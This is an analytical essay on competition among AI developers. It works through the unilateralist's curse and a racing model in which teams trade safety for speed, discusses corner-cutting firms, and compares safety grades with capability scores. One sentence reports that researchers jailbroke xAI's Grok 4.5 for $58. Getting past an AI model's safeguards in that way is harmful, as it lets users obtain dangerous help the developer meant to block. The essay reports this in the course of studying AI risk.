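Competition could favour carelessness in several ways. People who underestimate the danger may be the only ones willing to start building. Careful people may also start, but lose to faster rivals. Or they may take the lead and then cut corners to keep it. The remedy depends on which of these is happening. Warning founders about the danger helps only if they underestimate it, and giving careful developers more money helps only if they are losing. If competition makes careful developers cut corners, the main remedy is to restrain all the competitors at once.

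### Who chooses to build

When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes how this causes problems even when they all want what is best for everyone, because each person estimates the action's value independently and every estimate contains some error. The paper uses the release of rabbits in Australia in 1859 as an example. Many people could have released them, but Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

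Suppose building AGI now would be worth −1 on some scale, so nobody should do it. Five developers, none of them selfish or biased, each estimate its value with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. A developer wrongly sees a gain if its error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five makes this mistake is about 58% (1 − 0.84^5), and with nine developers it would be 79%.

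If the developers pooled their estimates and acted on the average, most of the error would cancel out. The average of five independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.45 (1/√5), so they would wrongly build about 1% of the time. But real developers read the same papers, hire each other's staff and test similar models, so their errors are probably correlated. Correlation makes a lone optimist less likely, but it also makes pooling less useful, because averaging doesn't remove shared errors.

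| Correlation between the developers' errors | At least one of five wrongly favours building | The average of their estimates wrongly favours building |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 58% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
| 1 (identical) | 16% | 16% |

Bostrom and colleagues accept that people often still disagree after sharing everything they know. In that case, everyone could demand a larger apparent benefit before acting. In one version of their model, each of four people should act only if they estimate the benefit to be above 1, rather than above 0. In the AGI example, this would cut the chance that one of four developers wrongly builds AGI from 50% to 9%. Everyone could also defer to a law or an institution, even if they privately think it is wrong.

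The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the word "curse". The model is consistent with this view. If building AGI were worth +1, the chance that all five developers would wrongly hold back would be about one in 10,000. Having many independent developers is therefore an advantage if AGI is a good idea, but a danger if it is a bad one. With a pause that needs everyone's agreement, the risk is instead that one developer blocks a good idea. If the pause were worth +1, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of the five would wrongly refuse to join.

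This selection effect differs from the one Yudkowsky proposed in 2008, which was about people who underestimate how hard AGI is to build. It doesn't fit the founders of today's companies very well, since several of them publicly warned about extinction before starting them. In the model, an action is also worth the same whoever takes it, but the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI thought it mattered a great deal who built AGI.

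But the founders could make a similar mistake. Suppose that starting another AI company does good only if the new company is more careful than the existing ones. Many people could start one, and those who overestimate how careful they will be are the most likely to go ahead. They can make this mistake even if they are entirely right about the danger of AI.

### How a race wears down caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model what happens once several teams are competing to build the first powerful AI:

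- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

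Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all the teams choose the same safety level, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut brings a gain of *εse*/*µ*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, the added chance that the team wins and then causes a disaster. Gain and cost balance when

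*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its safety level alone. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team becomes less likely to win. Its own recklessness will then probably not matter, while a cut in safety improves its chances as much as before.

Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with *µ* = 2, gives these chances of disaster:

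| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Knowledge raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak will take risks to compensate. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but its lead over the runner-up limits how safe it can be. The safety level it can maintain is *s* = lead/*e*, so it can take few precautions in a close race.

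There are exceptions. If skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk slightly when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because weak teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

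The most capable team wins in all three versions of this model, although people often cite it as a reason to expect the reckless to win. When teams know only their own capability, the more capable ones even choose higher safety levels. The danger comes from competition, which makes every team less careful than it would otherwise be.

However, a team that refused to cut safety would usually lose. With five teams, *e* = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the ordinary safety level is 0.4. If one team insisted on complete safety while the other four stayed at 0.4, it would win about 3% of the time instead of 20%. Even with the highest possible capability, it would win only 24% of the time (0.7^4). Its complete safety would lower the overall chance of disaster only from 60% to 58%.

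All these figures depend on strong assumptions. In the model, a single race has a single winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit. The teams are equally hostile to one another and choose their safety levels without making agreements, and no government intervenes. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested adding a regulator and argued that teams may need some safety just to be effective in the real world.

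The second point is a good one, because an agent that deletes its customers' files is both unsafe and hard to sell, so precautions against such failures help a developer compete. Precautions against a catastrophe that has never happened mostly slow a developer down, and the model fits those much better. It also fits the weakening of the pause pledges fairly well, since some of the companies that relaxed their pledges cited their competitors as a reason.

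The model also suggests that developers should be more open about their precautions than about their capabilities. Anthropic gave a related reason for redacting METR's report, which was that the details would help rivals speed up. In the model, by contrast, rivals learn only how strong a team is.

### Are reckless companies incompetent?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* that a company careless about safety can still be competent enough to build something dangerous, because "corner-cutting is often competitive". Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after managers had played down flaws in a flight control system. Both companies were giants in highly competitive industries, and still are. Yudkowsky and Soares think the pressure to bring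 high-performance products to market sooner and more cheaply led to the corner-cutting in both cases.

These examples show that reckless companies aren't always incompetent. They are much weaker evidence that recklessness helps, because both companies were already huge and could survive mistakes that might have ruined a smaller one. Boeing also lost its lead in airliner deliveries to Airbus in 2019, after regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and stayed behind for years. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the settlements and the damage to both brands, but say it isn't obvious that the companies are less competitive overall.

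It also matters whether customers can notice the corner-cutting. Volkswagen's customers couldn't tell that the company had rigged its cars to pass emissions tests, and airline passengers can't inspect flight software. Customers will quickly notice if an AI model writes bad code, but not if its developer skipped a test for whether it would help build a weapon. A company can therefore excel at the work its customers see while neglecting the rest.

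xAI is the best example among AI developers. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a headline from July 2025 about the company winning a US Defense Department contract while its most advanced chatbot was still identifying as Adolf Hitler. A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Grok 4.5 a score of 54 on its Intelligence Index. This put xAI fourth among all developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and ahead of Google. Grok 4.5 was also the model that researchers at FAR.AI could jailbreak for $58. Poor safeguards evidently did not stop xAI from building a strong model.

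### The case for a careful developer at the front

If careless companies can build powerful AI, careful people may conclude that they should compete with them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will build AGI soon, whatever careful people do.
2. A careful developer can reach the front without giving up its caution.
3. There it can study the strongest models, persuade rivals and governments to adopt better practices, and use any lead to slow down.
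4. These benefits outweigh the harm of adding another competitor.
5. Careful people should therefore build AGI.

The claim that somebody else will build it has some support. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best models with downloadable weights were on average four months behind the best closed ones. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all stopped, other developers might have reached the same level within months, though having no leaders to imitate would probably have slowed them down. But the claim is also partly self-fulfilling, because if everyone expects others to continue, the race goes on even if nobody wants it. Axios reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who raced because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

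Anthropic is the main evidence that a careful developer can reach the front, since it has both leading models and the best safety grade, a C+. In the racing model, a team that took every precaution would have almost no chance of getting there. Either precautions slow developers less than they do in the model, or Anthropic takes far fewer of them than complete safety would require. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the second explanation and complain that Anthropic changes its commitments at the last minute when it can't meet them. Both explanations are probably partly true, because some safety work improves the product and a C+ is far from complete safety.

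Using a lead to slow down has become less realistic because leads have become shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capability index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. A developer with no clear lead can still delay a model, as Anthropic did, but it can't wait long without falling behind.

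Influence over other developers may be a better reason for a cautious developer to work at the frontier. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, which suggests that good practices can spread, though so can bad ones, as when one developer after another weakened its pledge to pause development.

The harm of adding a competitor is the hardest part to measure. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% without the careful developer. If it joins, it has a 25% chance of winning, and the risk when it wins is 10%. Joining would still do more harm than good if it made rivals slightly more reckless, raising the risk when one of them wins from 20% to more than about 23% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 23.3% = 20%). If it made them more careful, joining would clearly help.

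The argument is more convincing as a reason for an existing careful developer to continue than as a reason to found a new one. Anthropic's rivals have already reacted to its arrival, and they might not slow down if it left. Anyone thinking of starting another company would have to weigh the competitive pressure it would add and whether its investors would let it stay careful.

### Comparing capability with safety grades

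If caution made developers much less capable, the companies with the best safety grades should have weaker models. The table compares the scores in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index with two measures of capability from around the same time. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, set so that GPT-5 scores 150.

| Developer | Safety score (out of 4.3) | Best model on Epoch's index, to mid-June | Best model on Artificial Analysis's index, July |
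|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 161.0 | 60 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 161.3 | 59 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 155.1 | 50 or less |
| Meta | 1.32 | 154.6 | 51 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 152.7 | 51 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 153.2 | 50 or less |
| xAI | 0.65 | 148.9 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 149.7 | 50 or less |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 135.3 | 50 or less |

On Epoch's index, the three companies with the best safety grades also have the three most capable models. If safety and capability were unrelated, there would be a one in 84 chance of this. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, is 0.95. Mistral's score is for a May 2025 model, but a newer one would probably not have changed the company's rank. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Mistral's October model scored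 below models from Z.ai and DeepSeek.

The match is looser on other measures. With Artificial Analysis's July scores, the correlation is between about 0.45 and 0.78, depending on how the four companies scoring 50 or less are ordered. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives March ratings based on people's votes for the better of two answers. xAI came second, behind Anthropic and just ahead of Google and OpenAI, and the correlation for the six graded companies listed is 0.6. But the top four were so close that people would have preferred the highest-rated of them to the lowest only about 53% of the time. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in Artificial Analysis's scores, and Google came next.

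None of these rankings supports a simple trade-off in which more careful companies have weaker models. But the nine companies are a small, non-random sample. The Future of Life Institute chose them partly by capability, so a company with weak models would never get a grade, whether it was careful, like the invented Corley, or careless, like Dunmore. Leaving out companies like Corley makes the correlation look stronger, while leaving out those like Dunmore makes it look weaker, so the overall effect is unclear. Moonshot, which had the third-best model in July, is also missing.

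Money could explain much of the pattern. A rich company can afford both a huge data centre and a large safety team. Caution might slow it down without putting it behind a poorer rival. If one company has ten times the computing power of another and uses a fifth of it on safety, it still has eight times its rival's total for everything else. Comparing the two would make caution look harmless, or even helpful. But money can't explain everything, since Meta and xAI have plenty and did much worse than Anthropic.

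The grades also reward disclosure, and four of the five lowest-graded companies didn't answer the institute's survey. Large American companies have policy staff to write frameworks and fill in questionnaires, and they face more questions from journalists and legislators. Some of the apparent difference in caution may therefore be a difference in disclosure. Disclosure probably doesn't explain all of it, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also got the three best grades for current harms, and those grades depend more on test results and incidents.

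Companies with stronger models also have more to be careful about. A model that can find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities needs safeguards that a weaker model doesn't. Capability would then lead to caution, and a company would have no reason to expect its models to improve if it became more careful.

If competition had made all nine companies less careful by the same amount, their ranking would be the same, so changes over time are better evidence of such pressure than comparisons between companies. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, Meta's rose, and those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud stayed the same. The institute had added two indicators and a reviewer, so small changes mean little. xAI fell from a D to an F in the month that its new model overtook Google's on Artificial Analysis's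 index, while Meta improved both its grade and its models.
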